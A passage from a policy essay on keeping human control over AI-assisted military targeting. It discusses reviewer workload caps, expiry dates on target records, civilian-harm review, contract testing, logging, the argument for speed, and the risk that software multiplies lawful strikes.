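The bill had received a committee vote, but Congress was still negotiating it when the Institute for Law & AI reviewed it. The previous year's act is law, and it requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, along with guidelines for buying new ones.

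On September 16 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None is a serving commander or Pentagon official, so the hearing recorded the critics' case without the military's reply.

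### Limits on time and workload

An army can limit reviewers' workload without a new law. It could require a minimum time for each target or cap how many one person may approve in a shift. Either rule would prevent approvals that are too fast to involve any checking. The main drawback is that the army would need more staff. The table assumes eight-hour shifts without breaks.

| Minutes per target | Cap per reviewer per shift | Reviewers for 340 targets a day | Reviewers for 1,000 |
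|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 4 | 11 |
| 20 | 24 | 15 | 42 |
| 60 | 8 | 43 | 125 |

A daily cap on approvals per reviewer is probably better than a minimum review time. A reviewer can wait out a 20-minute timer without opening the film, and he has a reason to do so if his superiors still expect 100 approvals by evening. A cap removes that expectation. It also means that a commander who has 15 reviewers and wants to strike 1,000 targets on the first day must find more reviewers, strike fewer targets or formally lower the standard.

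In medicine, American regulations already limit a laboratory technician to examining 100 slides a day for signs of cervical cancer. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) studied technicians who used an imaging system to pick out the parts of each slide to examine, and found that their accuracy fell significantly when they reviewed more than 100 slides a day. This work resembles checking what an AI detector flags, although slides do not move and the technicians are not under fire. An army could find its own limit by planting known errors in reviewers' queues and raising the workload until they start to miss more of them.

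Reserving a decision for a named person also keeps everyone from assuming that someone else decided. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, says a human must remain the "final decider". Some evidence suggests that responsibility changes how people work. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), volunteers who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias than others.

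Requiring one officer to sign for every strike creates a bottleneck. If she had 340 strikes to sign for in an eight-hour day, she would have about 85 seconds for each, and her signature would soon mean little. The rule works better for a short list of decisions, such as striking a building of a type that normally has a civilian use, or lowering the score at which software marks someone as a target. Lowering that score can affect thousands of people, yet an engineer could do it in a settings menu.

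Requiring software to show alternatives keeps a commander from seeing only one explanation of how a building is being used. The treaty's presumption of civilian use suggests that if the object looks like a house, school or place of worship, the screen should always show civilian use as a possibility, with the evidence for and against it. The extra reading takes time, and reviewers may learn to skip a line that appears for every target. No one has yet tested the rule in a headquarters.

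### Limits on data, contracts and training

An expiry date on each target record would prevent strikes like the one at Minab, which was based on a record that nobody had confirmed for years. Unlike a warning, which planners can click past, an expiry date would block the target until someone confirmed what the building was used for. Checking 5,000 buildings once a year, at 20 minutes each, would take 1,667 hours, or roughly one analyst's working year. That is a small workload for a military that can plan it in peacetime. A hurried analyst might renew the date after checking only the coordinates, so the record should list what he checked. Anything that moves would need checking far more often than once a year.

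Civilian-harm specialists ensure that someone in a review looks for civilians while others look for the enemy. Their maps and reports also give the staff a source other than the target database. Just Security argues that armies should judge targeting software partly by how well it identifies civilians and protected buildings, which these specialists could help test. Protecting the teams is harder than creating them. A 2022 law required the Pentagon to have a center for civilian protection, yet Hegseth was later able to cut most of the staff who did this work. A stronger rule would require the specialists' review before certain targets could be approved, so that cutting the team would also slow the strikes. Because a small team could then hold up urgent operations, the rule would need an emergency exception with a named person responsible for using it.

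A contract could state who must detect outdated records and how often the software must succeed, so that the military and the supplier don't each expect the other to catch bad data. Before accepting the software, the buyer could plant 200 outdated records in a test copy of the database and count how many the software flags. These requirements would raise the price, and the supplier would want protection from blame for data it cannot correct. The officers who use the software would also need to be told the test result, since few of them will read the contract.

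A single company may lack the bargaining power to insist on such terms. In February 2026 Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security. The dispute was over limits on use, not data quality, but it suggests that the government will keep safeguards only if they are part of the rules for all suppliers.

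Training with planted errors teaches officers that the software can be wrong. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 people ran a simulated control system with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate overreliance. The sample was small and the participants were not soldiers. The training takes time and could make officers too suspicious, so exercises should include correct warnings that trainees lose points for ignoring.

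Logs help an army work out later what went wrong. A useful log would record the software version, what the screen showed, which evidence each person opened and for how long, and who approved the target. After the Minab strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). A complete log would answer the first question and part of the second. It could show that an officer had a picture open for 40 seconds, but not whether he thought about it. Logs also need storage and protection from enemy spies, and officers who fear blame may open every file just to leave a record. Even so, a log would show when one person had approved too many targets to have checked each one carefully, such as 900 in an hour.

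### The argument for speed

Commanders can reply that these safeguards would make their own side slower than the enemy. Admiral Cooper said that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". An artillery battery that escapes during a review can kill soldiers or civilians an hour later, and reviewers will not count those deaths as results of the delay. Hegseth also rejects the charge that machines have taken over, telling senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

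Critics accept that a human approves the strike, but they think this is not control if that person has no time to examine the evidence. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the question is how fast one chooses to "run with scissors", or can risk not doing so, and that the present approach is to sprint.

As the launcher example showed, the case for speed is much stronger for targets about to move than for fixed buildings. A single set of limits would be dangerously slow for urgent targets or too loose for fixed ones. An army could apply the workload cap, the expiry date and the civilian-harm review to fixed targets, and use a shorter check and a later inquiry for urgent ones. Officers would be tempted to call more targets urgent, so a senior officer outside the targeting team should review how often they do so.

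### When too many lawful targets become the problem

These safeguards all aim to prevent mistakes, but Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that software could make war more destructive even if it made no mistakes. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armies have never struck everything they lawfully could, partly for moral and practical reasons and partly because they could not find and process so many targets. Software weakens the last restraint. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day. At that rate, the system would produce 18,250 in a year.

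The law weighs the expected harm to civilians from each attack against that attack's military advantage, but sets no limit on the total harm from a campaign. Thousands of lawful attacks could therefore destroy a city. Shereshevsky thinks the danger is greatest where the two sides hate each other and have few moral or practical reasons to hold back.

Shereshevsky and Shany consider several remedies, including a stricter rule of proportionality. The law could presume that a strike prepared with a decision-support system is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that states would have to agree on what "high-value" means. These limits could also reward a defender for placing more of its soldiers and weapons among civilians.

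A fixed cap on civilian deaths per strike also would not limit the total. Under a cap of five, an army that made 100 strikes a year and killed five civilians in each would kill 500. An army that made 18,250 strikes and killed one civilian in each would also obey the rule, but would kill 18,250. Allowing strikes only on high-value targets would limit the total better, but an army could label lesser targets as high-value. If the rule were stricter for software than for people, it could encourage an army to avoid the cap by using a less accurate human process.

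Shereshevsky presents the argument as theory, not an empirical finding. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software or would still attack as widely as their staffs could manage. Commanders could also object that striking more military targets quickly might shorten a war and save lives. Both possibilities are hard to test because nobody can rerun a war without the software.

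The workload cap would partly restore the old restraint, though its purpose is to improve checking. If each target needs 20 minutes of a trained reviewer's time, 20 reviewers can approve no more than 480 in an eight-hour day, however many the software proposes. The commander then has to decide which targets matter. A government that wanted to strike more could still hire more reviewers.
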